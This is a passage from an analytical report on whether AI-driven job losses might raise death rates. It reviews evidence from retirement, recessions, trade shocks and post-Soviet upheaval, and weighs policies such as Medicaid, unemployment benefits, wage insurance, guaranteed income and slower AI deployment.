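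Austria's case is closer to AI displacement because the men left work through the unemployment system. The government extended unemployment benefits in some regions, which let older workers there stop work about three years earlier than those elsewhere. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2018) estimated that each year of earlier exit raised men's risk of premature death by 6.8 per cent, which Kuhn and colleagues later reduced to 5.5 per cent. They found no significant effect on women, although the policy led women to leave work 8.5 months earlier and men only 5.5 months earlier. *Fatal Attraction*, an earlier analysis of manual workers by Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, found more deaths from heart and circulatory disease among the men.

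In Spain, by contrast, losing access to early retirement was followed by higher mortality. People who began paying into the pension system before 1967 could retire at 60, but most who began later had to wait until 65. *The Effect of Removing Early Retirement on Mortality* (Bellés-Obrero, Jiménez-Martín and Ye, 2025) compared people who started paying in during 1966 with people of the same age who started in 1967. The later starters worked about four months longer on average, and their probability of dying between 60 and 69 was 11 per cent higher.

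The harm was concentrated among people in low-skilled, stressful or physically demanding jobs. It was close to zero among those who had paid in long enough to qualify for a part-time job with a partial pension. An effect this large from four months of extra work is surprising. Lost income could account for part of it, because the rule also denied a pension to people who had already lost their jobs by 60.

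Results from other countries are just as mixed. Norwegians who could draw a pension two to five years earlier died at the same rate as others. Male army officers in Sweden and male civil servants in the Netherlands had lower death rates if they could retire early. But a Dutch tax break that encouraged people to keep working reduced the risk of death among men in their early sixties by about a third over five years. *The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022) collected 576 results from 61 studies. Retirement improved health in 36 per cent of the results and worsened it in 15 per cent. Results for deaths tended to differ from those for other health measures. *Impact of retirement transition on health, well-being and health behaviours* (2025), a review of 15 earlier reviews, also found the evidence inconclusive.

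This is good evidence against the idea that people generally die sooner when they lose their daily purpose. Many people seem to benefit from stopping work, especially if it was wearing them out. Most office jobs are less physically demanding than construction or mining, so losing one would bring less relief, though high-pressure call centre jobs might be an exception.

Retirement is still an imperfect guide to displacement. People expect to retire, and their friends retire at around the same age. Being unable to find work at 35 is less socially accepted, so the retirement studies may understate the harm from losing a job to AI. But far fewer people die at 35 than at 62, so the same percentage increase in mortality would cause many fewer deaths.

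### How much people want to work

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. Jacobs asked those with jobs what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. Most said they would quit for their full salary or less, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share was 21 per cent among white-collar workers and 17 per cent among manual and service workers, so attachment to work is not limited to professionals.

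Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 26 per cent pay and benefits, 23 per cent the company of other people, and 17 per cent status. The share for pay is probably too low. About a third of the workers Jacobs classified gave their highest rating to two or three of these values, and ties went to the rarest of them, which was never pay. Jacobs reports that the main comparisons between groups still hold without the tie-breaking rule.

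What people would do with their time varied with what they valued in work. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79 per cent would choose leisure or travel. Most of those who valued purpose would volunteer or look after someone, and most of those who valued status would start a business or look for another job. Many people could apparently find a substitute for their present work if they were still paid. That would be harder for those who valued status if AI had also taken most of the other jobs.

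TIME (2026) reports a smaller poll of just over 1,000 people from 60 countries, in which 52 per cent preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent preferred one with guaranteed incomes. The poll averaged fewer than 20 people per country, so the result is only a rough indication.

These surveys show that income wouldn't fully compensate many people for losing their jobs, but not that the loss would make anyone ill. People may also be poor judges of how they would feel, and choosing to leave a job is very different from being forced out of it.

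### Harm to people who keep their jobs

AI could also affect workers who keep their jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that workers value both producing something useful and the difference they personally make. If a machine could do the task, the worker's output is just as useful, but the worker makes less of a difference, even if nobody uses the machine.

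If a translator produces a text worth 100 to readers who would otherwise have a clumsy version worth 40, the translator contributes 60. If a machine could produce a version worth 90, the translator would contribute only 10, even though readers would still get the same text from the translator.

If wages can adjust, employers have to pay more to fill the job because it has become less satisfying. This may make a machine worth buying when it wasn't before. If existing contracts fix the wage, the workers bear the loss. Gans also shows that a developer can profit from inventing such a machine even when the invention makes society worse off, because it weakens the human alternative against which the developer sets its price.

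One of Jacobs's results fits this model. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept less money to quit, and the difference was larger among those who valued purpose or companionship at work than among those who worked for pay. This pattern would appear if AI had already made their work feel less worthwhile. Jacobs warns that finding work less worthwhile could instead lead people to expect replacement, or that pessimists might both expect to be replaced and ask for less.

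Automation may make work only slightly less meaningful. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a study by Milena Nikolova and colleagues of 20 European countries, where robot use grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2020. That growth was associated with a 3.5 per cent fall in how meaningful the average worker found their job.

Fear of replacement could do more damage. The same article describes a survey, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026, that questioned IT workers twice. Those who felt more at risk from AI tended to work compulsively to protect their jobs, and then to burn out. The link was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) adds that psychiatrists at the University of Florida have proposed the name "Artificial Intelligence Replacement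 Dysfunction" for the anxiety and loss of purpose that follow displacement by AI. The proposal doesn't show how common or dangerous the condition is, and the survey linked fear of AI to burnout, not to death.

The best reason to take fear seriously as a cause of death is that fatal heart attacks rose among East German men in 1990, before most of the job losses. But fear should have harmed women as well.

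Many more people can also fear losing their jobs than actually lose them. In Jacobs's survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers and 29 per cent of manual and service workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years. Suppose displacement raised the death rate of 5 per cent of workers by 15 per cent, while fear raised the death rate of another 40 per cent by 2 per cent. Fear would then cause slightly more deaths, raising the total among workers by 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for displacement. Nobody has measured the effect of fear on deaths well enough to know whether 2 per cent is too high or too low.

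### Alcohol and drugs

Dangerous substances are the best-supported cause of death during economic upheaval. The evidence comes from Russia's experience with alcohol and from the American states where OxyContin was not widely distributed.

For AI job losses to cause similar deaths, displaced workers would need easy access to something dangerous and be inclined to use it. They would have access to alcohol and, in the United States, to fentanyl.

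It's less clear whether displaced office workers would use these drugs as much as laid-off factory workers did. Even if job losses tripled the 2019 rate of drug deaths among American graduates, that rate would be less than half the rate among people without a degree. But researchers don't know what has protected graduates. Graduates should keep most of that protection after losing a job if it comes from their education, habits or upbringing, but they could lose it if it comes from the job itself or its income and prospects.

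The Great Recession is mildly reassuring because deaths of despair did not increase in the places that lost the most jobs, but that was before fentanyl became widespread. The danger would be greatest if a new drug arrived in the same years as the layoffs, as cheap vodka did in Russia. AI wouldn't make that coincidence more likely in any obvious way, so drug markets matter more to this risk than the labour market does.

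### Public services, towns and families

Failing public services seem the least likely cause to carry over to rich countries. Even in Russia, researchers have found little evidence that worse health care caused much of the mortality crisis. The breakdown of policing and of the government's finances may have mattered more, but it happened at the same time as the other changes, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

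AI could reduce tax revenue if income moves from wages to lightly taxed profits, but a government that still functions can change its taxes. That would be harder for countries such as the Philippines, because much of the profit might go abroad.

There is better evidence that the decline of whole communities causes deaths. About half of the additional deaths after NAFTA were among people over 65, few of whom could have lost a job themselves. Some widows may instead have lost financial help from their families.

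If EIG is right that exposure to AI is spread fairly evenly, few places would suffer as much as the factory towns did. Towns where office workers live are also less likely to depend on one employer. Exceptions would include cities that depend on call centres and the technology hubs that Chakravorti expects to be hit hardest.

AI job losses could affect families even where the local economy does well. So far AI seems to have mostly harmed people at the start of their careers, who tend to receive money from their parents. Parents might have to support adult children for longer, which is a different strain from an elderly parent losing a child's help with the rent. If AI began to displace people in their forties and fifties, the effects within families would look more like those Finkelstein and colleagues suspect after NAFTA.

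### Would fewer office jobs mean fewer deaths?

In the Great Recession, losses of factory jobs raised American mortality, while losses of other jobs lowered it. If the same pattern held for AI, losing office jobs would also lower mortality.

Suppose AI reduced employment by 5 per cent of the adult population, about 14 million jobs, none of them in factories. If mortality fell by 1.1 per cent for each percentage point of lost employment, it would fall by 5.5 per cent in total. The United States has about 3 million deaths a year, so some 165,000 fewer people would die annually. The standard error given by Finkelstein and colleagues implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 per cent per point. This statistical uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty about whether the estimate applies to AI at all.

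The estimate combines all jobs outside manufacturing, including those of builders, waiters and estate agents. Nobody has published a separate figure for office jobs. The prediction also assumes that the effect depends on how many jobs of each kind disappear, regardless of whether a recession or a technology removed them.

That assumption is doubtful because most of the deaths avoided in the recession were among people who had no job to lose. Finkelstein infers that the main benefit came from side effects of the downturn. The best-supported of these is cleaner air, which probably resulted from less driving, construction and electricity use. If AI makes the economy grow, it will probably increase most of these activities, and its data centres also need a lot of power. But people who lost office jobs would drive less at rush hour, so part of the benefit might remain.

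If cleaner air explains the whole fall in deaths, an AI boom would bring almost none of the benefit. If it explains only a fifth, the low end of Finkelstein and colleagues' range, most of the benefit has no known cause, so we can't say whether an AI boom would bring it.

Suppose the side effects disappear and only the harm to displaced workers remains. The 14 million displaced workers would be about 7 per cent of people aged 16 to 64, an age group that accounts for about a quarter of all deaths. If the displaced workers' death rate rose by 15 per cent, as some estimates for mass layoffs suggest, total deaths would rise by about 0.25 per cent, or 7,500 a year. The figure would be lower if most of these workers were young, and higher if many never worked again or if their families suffered too.

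Recessions may also be a poor guide to AI job losses because people who lost jobs in 2009 could reasonably expect the economy to recover, whereas AI may remove some kinds of work for good. But after the Great Recession, mortality fell even where employment was slow to recover.

A more serious worry is that displaced office workers may find no comparable work. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that losing a factory job is unusually harmful because the next job is so much worse. If so, an insurance clerk of 50 who has to take a job in a shop could lose as much as a machinist, and losing many office jobs could be just as harmful as losing factory jobs. If it were, mortality in this example would rise by 7 per cent, or about 210,000 extra deaths a year.

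So the same loss of jobs could mean 165,000 fewer deaths a year, 7,500 more or 210,000 more, depending on which explanation of the American results is correct. The fall in deaths seems unlikely because it relies on benefits that probably came from lower output. The rise of 210,000 is also hard to believe because part of the harm from factory closures came from the decline of particular towns.

Office workers will probably cope better with job loss than factory workers. On average they have more savings and better health, and they can do their jobs for many different employers. Mortality did not rise among better-educated Americans in the Great Recession, and the best-paid factory workers coped well with competition from Chinese imports.

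These advantages belong mainly to experienced professionals, and they would help less if AI reduced demand for the same skills everywhere at once. A receptionist may have no more savings than a machinist had, and beginners have had little time to save. A moderate, gradual loss of office jobs seems most likely to cause a small rise in deaths that would be hard to detect in national figures. The American estimates are little help in predicting deaths from a sudden loss on the scale of East Germany's.

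### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes from 1 (highest) to 6 in two ways. The evidence ranking is based on how well researchers have shown that a cause raised deaths in earlier shocks, and the other on how likely it is to raise deaths if AI displaces many workers.

| Cause | Evidence | Likelihood under AI | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs | 1 | 4 | A rise in overdoses or alcohol deaths among displaced graduates |
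| Decline of a town or family network | 2 | 5 | Falling populations and tax revenue in cities that depend on office work |
| Lost status, routine and purpose | 3 | 2 | Normal death rates among displaced people whose income is fully replaced |
| Lost income | 4 | 1 | Earnings that recover within a year or two of displacement |
| Lost insurance or services | 5 | 3, mainly in the United States | A rise in the number of uninsured people in exposed occupations |
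| Failing public services | 6 | 6 | Tax revenue that falls for several years while output grows |

The evidence for status and for income is similar enough in strength that their ranks could easily be reversed. In most studies of job loss, people lost both at once, and retirement separates the two only for older people. The table omits fear of replacement because nobody has yet shown that it affects death rates.

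The most useful new evidence would come from linking payroll records to death records, as Sullivan and von Wachter did for Pennsylvania. Researchers could compare death rates between office workers who lost their jobs when a firm adopted AI and similar workers at firms that didn't, then check whether the difference was smaller where benefits replaced more of the lost pay. Deaths among people in their twenties are so rare that such a study would need a very large sample or many years of data. Hospital admissions for overdoses, self-harm and alcohol would give an earlier warning.

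## Policies that reduced deaths, and what they suggest for AI

Alcohol controls probably saved more lives than any other policy in these cases, but they don't replace a lost salary or health plan. Researchers have studied several policies that do, along with programmes that help people find new work. The most useful studies measured deaths or serious illness, because a policy can be popular or get people back to work without any evidence that it saves lives.

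### Health insurance

The best evidence on deaths comes from Medicaid. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 led many states to extend it to most poor adults, but at different times, and some never did. Wyse and Meyer, in *Saved by Medicaid*, linked the 2010 census to tax records to follow 37 million adults on low incomes. They compared changes in death rates between states that had extended Medicaid and states that had not. They registered their methods in advance, so they could not pick the method that gave the most striking result.

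Extending Medicaid raised enrolment among low-income adults by 12 percentage points and lowered their death rate by 2.5 per cent. The effect on people who gained cover must have been much larger. In a group of 100,000 low-income adults, of whom 1,000 would normally die in a year, the extension would enrol another 12,000 and prevent 25 deaths. If the new members had the same risk as everyone else, 120 of them would have died without cover, so their risk would fall by about 21 per cent. According to TIME, the policy saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022. It cost the government about $5.4 million per life saved, well below the value that economists commonly place on a life.

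States chose whether to extend Medicaid, and those that refused differ from the others in many ways. Several of those that refused had low vaccination rates during the pandemic, which could make the benefit of Medicaid look larger than it was in the last two years of the study. The 21 per cent figure also depends on who enrolled. If sick people were more likely to sign up, Medicaid prevented a smaller share of enrollees' deaths.

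The Medicaid estimate comes from poor people who gained insurance, while AI might take insurance away from people who were better off. Suppose a million displaced workers in their forties became uninsured, and 2,500 of them would normally die in a year. Applying the estimate in reverse gives about 650 additional deaths. The true figure would probably be lower, because office workers tend to be healthier and some could pay for treatment from savings. Still, no other policy discussed here has such strong evidence that it prevents deaths from all causes.

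### Unemployment benefits

*Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) linked employment, hospital and death records for all of Brazil. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had 23 per cent higher mortality over the following eight years than similar men who kept theirs. Accidents, assaults and other external causes accounted for about half of the increase. Women who were laid off lost just as much income, but their health did not clearly suffer.

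Brazilians who have claimed unemployment benefits can't claim again if they are laid off within 16 months of their previous layoff. Amorim and colleagues compared men laid off in the 60 days before this limit with men laid off in the 60 days after it. The two groups should be almost identical, because few employers would time a dismissal around a worker's previous claim. The men who qualified could receive about 80 per cent of their old pay for three to five months. In the first year, they received on average 1,776 reais more in benefits and earned 741 reais less from work than those who didn't qualify, so they were about 1,000 reais better off.

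Among men aged 35 and over, qualifying for benefits reduced hospital admissions from external causes by 60 per cent, roughly enough to cancel the increase that job loss causes at this age. Among younger men, these admissions rose by 23 per cent, though this could easily be due to chance. Across all ages, deaths from external causes fell by 24 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance, while deaths from illness barely changed. Deaths from all causes fell by about 13 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

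The best result applies to only one age group and one kind of harm, and the study found no effect on admissions for men of all ages combined. The result is still fairly convincing, because older men on either side of the limit had similar admission rates before they lost their jobs. However, Brazil is unusually violent, and these men had all been laid off twice in a short time. An office worker in Ohio is much less likely to be assaulted after a layoff.

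Job loss does not seem to have harmed the health of Brazilian men with a college degree, although they lost about the same share of their income as other men. Their hospital admissions did not clearly rise, and their mortality fell, if anything. They made up only 7 per cent of the sample, so this is weak evidence that graduates displaced by AI would cope better than factory workers did.

In *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026) used quarterly records from 1995 to 2010 to study suicides in American counties after mass layoffs, in which at least 50 workers from one employer claimed unemployment benefits within five weeks. They found that suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose sharply in the quarter after a mass layoff, but that the rise was more than 25% smaller where the state's maximum benefit was $100 a week higher.

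States with generous benefits differ from others, so something else about them may have helped. But suicides rose only after the layoffs, which makes a coincidence less likely. Hill and colleagues found that neither layoffs nor benefits affected drug overdoses. An earlier study by Wu and Evangelist, which used yearly figures, found that benefits reduced opioid deaths after layoffs. Robots also led to fewer overdose deaths in states with more generous benefits than in states with less generous ones. Hill and colleagues may have found no effect because addiction takes longer than three months to kill someone.

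Longer unemployment benefits may not help everyone. Ahammer and Packham found in *Dying to Work* that when Austrian women became eligible for nine more weeks of benefits, they filled fewer prescriptions for opioids and antidepressants, but men became more likely to have heart trouble. Kuhn and colleagues also found higher mortality among Austrian men whom longer benefits had allowed to leave work early. Both policies gave people money but also kept them out of work for longer, and perhaps the time out of work harmed men more than the money helped them. The evidence is therefore better for higher payments over a limited time than for very long ones, although limited payments would run out for people who can't find another job.

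### Help with finding work

Active labour-market programmes include job search help, retraining, wage subsidies and public jobs. *The public health effect of economic crises and alternative policy responses* (Stuckler and others, 2009) examined their effects in 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. When unemployment rose by 1 per cent (apparently meaning one percentage point), suicides among people under 65 rose by 0.79 per cent. Each extra $10 per inhabitant spent on these programmes reduced that rise by 0.038 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.004 to 0.071).

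At that rate, a country would have to spend about $210 more per inhabitant to eliminate the link between unemployment and suicide. A later study by Reeves and others, summarised in *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, covered men in 24 European countries and found a weaker effect of 0.026 points per $10. Its figures imply a cost of about $360 per inhabitant.

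These two estimates cover many of the same countries, so they don't independently confirm each other. *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors* describes a search of research up to October 2018 that found only six studies of unemployment policy and suicide, all of which compared whole countries or states. Countries that spend heavily on job programmes, such as Denmark and Sweden, also have strong unions, generous benefits and good health care, so it's hard to know which of these protected people.

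Even if the original estimate is right, job programmes would prevent few suicides. Stuckler and others calculated that a one-point rise in unemployment would cause about 310 extra suicides across the European Union. Spending an extra $10 per inhabitant on these programmes, or nearly $5 billion in total, would prevent about 15 of them. If unemployment rose by five points, the same money would prevent about 75, at some $65 million each. That is far more than Medicaid cost per life saved. Governments may have good reasons to fund job programmes, but suicide prevention can't be the main one.

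The same study found that a one-point rise in unemployment also came with about 630 fewer road deaths, which was twice the number of extra suicides. It found no consistent rise in total deaths. But larger shocks looked worse, with deaths from alcohol abuse rising by 28 per cent when unemployment rose by more than three points.

Randomised trials would settle more of these questions, but few exist. *Interventions to reduce the impact of unemployment and economic hardship* points out that by the time researchers have funding and ethical approval for a trial, the worst of a recession may be over. It cites an earlier review that found ten trials of extra income, none of which had measured health.

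### Retraining people displaced by trade

Since 1962, the United States has tried to help workers displaced by imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining, income support and, for a time, help with health insurance premiums. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, reviews the programme's record. The studies measured jobs and earnings, not health, so they can't show whether the programme saved lives.

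Studies also disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program that retrains workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, raised earnings. In a 2012 evaluation, the research company Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and pay, but they had not recovered the earnings they lost while training. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. In 2018, however, the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 during training.

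Hyman's method is more convincing than Mathematica's. Within the same industry, some government investigators approved many more applications than others did, and workers couldn't choose their investigator. Comparing workers who got a lenient investigator with those who got a strict one is therefore close to a random trial. The people in Mathematica's two groups may have differed in ways that no survey recorded. Hyman also followed people for longer, which matters because training costs money at once and pays off slowly. However, the gains faded over time in states where training was short.

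But the programme reached few of the people it was meant for. Its rules were at first so strict that officials approved no applications until November 1969. Chinese imports later eliminated up to 2 million jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even if the training saved lives, it could have had little effect on national death rates with so few people enrolled.

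Economists could link Hyman's data to death records and compare death rates in the same two groups of workers. This would be an inexpensive way to test whether retraining protects health, and it would give useful results well before anyone could finish a trial of retraining for AI.

### Minimum wages and tax credits

Raising low pay also seems to prevent some suicides. Dow, Godøy and colleagues, in *Can Economic Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?*, compared American states before and after they changed their minimum wage or their version of the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced non-drug suicides among adults with little education by 2.7 per cent, and the same rise in the tax credit reduced them by 3.0 per cent. Neither policy had a significant effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol.

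Dow and colleagues estimate that raising both the minimum wage and the Earned Income Tax Credit by 10 per cent would prevent more than 700 suicides a year, about 1.4 per cent of the American total. States don't choose these policies at random, but suicides fell only after the changes, which makes it more likely that the policies were responsible.

Both policies help only people who have a job, which is their main limitation as a response to AI. They could protect an office clerk who ends up working in a shop, but not one who can't find work. A higher minimum wage might also encourage some employers to replace people with software sooner.

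### Cash

The best studies of extra cash have found little or no improvement in health, even though cash should protect people if lost income is what harms them. This matters because many proposals for an economy with much less human work rely on regular payments to everyone.

Lotteries can help test whether money itself reduces deaths, because chance decides who gets it. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winning had no detectable effect on adults' death rates or hospital use, though it may have slightly reduced their use of mental health medication. The study could rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as the gap between rich and poor Swedes would suggest. However, Swedes already have universal health care and generous benefits,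 which may have left little for extra money to improve.

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income took place in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped pay for it. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people with low incomes, aged 21 to 40, to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues report in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that the larger payments reduced stress and hunger at first, but these gains faded after the first year. Neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in physical health. People who received $1,000 a month used hospitals somewhat more, and a companion study found that they worked a little over an hour less each week.

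The trial couldn't have detected an effect on deaths. If about 2 in 1,000 people like these die each year, about six of the 1,000 recipients would have died in three years, and a 15 per cent reduction would have prevented about one death.

These results are good evidence that modest sums don't make poor people in rich countries much healthier within a few years. They are much weaker evidence about replacing lost wages, because the money added to the participants' income. Participants could also still find work, and their neighbours, their town and the government's tax revenue had not suffered a shock.

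The amounts are different too. A worker who had earned $60,000 a year and now received $12,000 would have lost four fifths of that income. The payment could prevent hunger but not the loss of a house. If millions of people lost their wages at once, the effects could also be worse than any small trial would show, because there would be fewer jobs and less government revenue. But being out of work might be less shameful if it were common.

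The Brazilian study is closer to the situation AI might create, because the people in it received money just after losing their pay. Recipients did not have to look for work or attend training, so the benefits were almost pure cash, and they seem to have prevented injuries. East Germans received far larger transfers for much longer, but those came with new hospitals and a new government. No study has measured how health changes when a country permanently replaces the wages of a large part of its workforce.

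### What people propose for AI

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI's effects on the economy. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter calls on leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI to complement people. It is four sentences long and names no programmes, so it can't be compared with the evidence. Its main value is to show how many leading economists take large-scale displacement seriously.

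Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This argument is sound for policies that would be useful anyway, such as better unemployment insurance, but less persuasive for expensive programmes that make sense only if AI displaces millions of workers. Equitable Growth's earlier review of trade assistance recommended fast help on a scale that matches the job losses, better training, and support for places as well as people.

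The table compares the main proposals with the closest policy that a government or researchers have tried.

| Proposal | Closest policy tried | Effect on deaths or serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance that doesn't depend on a job | Medicaid extensions | Fewer deaths among poor adults |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Benefits in Brazil and US states | Fewer injuries and suicides in some groups |
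| Job search help and public jobs | European programmes | Possibly fewer suicides |
| Retraining | US trade assistance | Not measured |
| Wage insurance | US scheme for workers over 50 | Not measured |
| Shorter hours | Four-day week trials | Better reported health, no data on deaths |
| Guaranteed income | Swedish lotteries and the US trial | No lasting gain, but untested as a replacement for wages |
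| Slower deployment | None that is close | Unknown |

Unemployment insurance has the advantage of already existing. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) proposes a national minimum benefit that would rise automatically when the labour market worsened. Increases wouldn't have to wait for Congress, which matters if suicides rise within three months of a layoff. But *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would need other measures as well. Most graduates who have never been hired, for instance, can't claim benefits.

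Some proposals would cover only people who lose their jobs to AI. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* recommends "AI transition insurance" for job losses directly related to automation, and Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out another version. A rule based on the cause of the job loss would be hard to apply. If a firm buys an AI system in the same year that its sales fall and then dismisses ten bookkeepers, nobody can say for certain which of them AI replaced. Trade assistance had the same problem, and workers waited months or years while officials investigated.

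The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends general help for anyone hit by an economic shock, because nobody knows which workers AI will displace. Subsidies for radiologists would have looked sensible ten years ago but would have been wasted. General help seems the better choice, and all the evidence that benefits prevent deaths comes from programmes that support people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

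Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under the trade programme, it paid workers over 50 up to $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and below that age. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to have a job over the next two years, and earned $18,000 more over four years. The insurance brought in more revenue than it cost. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that Anthropic supports wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing if AI causes only moderate unemployment.

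If losing a factory job is so harmful because pay falls, wage insurance could save lives more cheaply than most alternatives, but this is a guess until someone checks the death records. It also wouldn't help people who can't find any job, and two years of payments would only postpone a permanent loss of pay.

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also asks employers to retrain people as their roles change and to decide in advance how to use the time that AI saves, instead of cutting staff by default. When robots arrived in German workplaces, many workers moved to new tasks with the same employer. But a voluntary request may have little effect on a firm whose competitors are cutting costs. Anthropic also has an interest in solutions that don't slow its sales.

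Cutting everyone's hours is another way to avoid layoffs. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours each and AI reduces the work by a tenth. The firm can dismiss ten people, or it can keep all 100 on 36 hours. If job loss raises a worker's risk of death by 15 per cent, the dismissals raise the average risk across the 100 by 1.5 per cent. Shorter hours would be safer unless the cut in pay raised everyone's risk by more than 1.5 per cent, which seems unlikely for a 10 per cent cut. Trials of a four-day week have found less burnout and better health, but the firms volunteered and kept pay the same. Sharing work would be much harder if AI replaced half of it, since few people could live on half their pay.

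A guaranteed income would reach people the other policies miss, including new graduates and those who never find another job, but it would be expensive for the protection it gave. Paying $1,000 a month to all 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. If 20 million people lost jobs that paid $60,000, replacing 70 per cent of their wages would cost $840 billion, about a quarter as much, and each of them would receive $42,000 a year instead of $12,000. Brookings describes other ideas for sharing the gains from AI, such as taxes on its use and public wealth funds. These could pay for either policy, but they have no track record of improving health.

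### Slowing deployment

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for AI and work into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Brakes, such as licences, taxes or rules on layoffs that governments could use to delay some uses of AI, are the least tested. None of the studies of deaths after economic shocks covers anything similar. Some evidence links slower privatisation to fewer deaths in Russian towns, but slowing privatisation is only distantly comparable to delaying AI.

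The best argument for delay is that protection takes time to build. The United States took seven years to approve its first application for trade assistance, and Chinese imports had done most of their damage before Congress expanded the program in 2009. If firms replaced people slowly, more of the reduction in jobs could come from retirement, and fewer people would be looking for new work in the same year. Equitable Growth notes that the United States could have used special safeguards to limit the surge in Chinese imports, but did not.

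A slower shock isn't always safer. Death rates rose for years in the places most exposed to NAFTA's gradual tariff cuts, but death rates fell during the Great Recession, which was much more sudden. Slowing AI would probably save lives only if governments used the time to prepare.

Slower deployment would also lead to deaths if AI speeds up medical research or makes care better and cheaper. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that displacement would cause 7,500 extra American deaths a year for ten years. If slower deployment halved this number, it would prevent 37,500 deaths. But suppose it also delayed by one year medical advances that would eventually reduce deaths by 1 per cent, or 30,000 a year. The delay would then lead to 30,000 deaths, slightly fewer than it prevented. If the advances would have reduced deaths by 2 per cent, it would lead to 60,000 deaths, many more than it prevented.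 Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

Slower growth would also leave less money for benefits and health care. If only one country slowed down, its firms might lose business to foreign competitors that used AI freely, and its workers might lose their jobs anyway.

One of Cornia's older cases shows that there are alternatives to a badly managed change besides delay. He cites an estimate that about a quarter of the enslaved people freed in the American South died or fell seriously ill between 1862 and 1870. Many had no land or medical care and lived in crowded camps. They needed housing, health care and a way to earn a living, and delaying their freedom would have been indefensible. The case for deploying AI quickly is far weaker than the case for ending slavery, so delay remains a reasonable option, but people would need the same kinds of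 support.

A government could also slow only some uses of AI. It might require notice and consultation before a company replaces the staff of a large office with AI, while leaving medical research alone. That would avoid much of the harm in the example above. These uses would be hard to separate in hospitals and insurance companies, where the same system might help a doctor make a diagnosis and replace the people who handle the bills.
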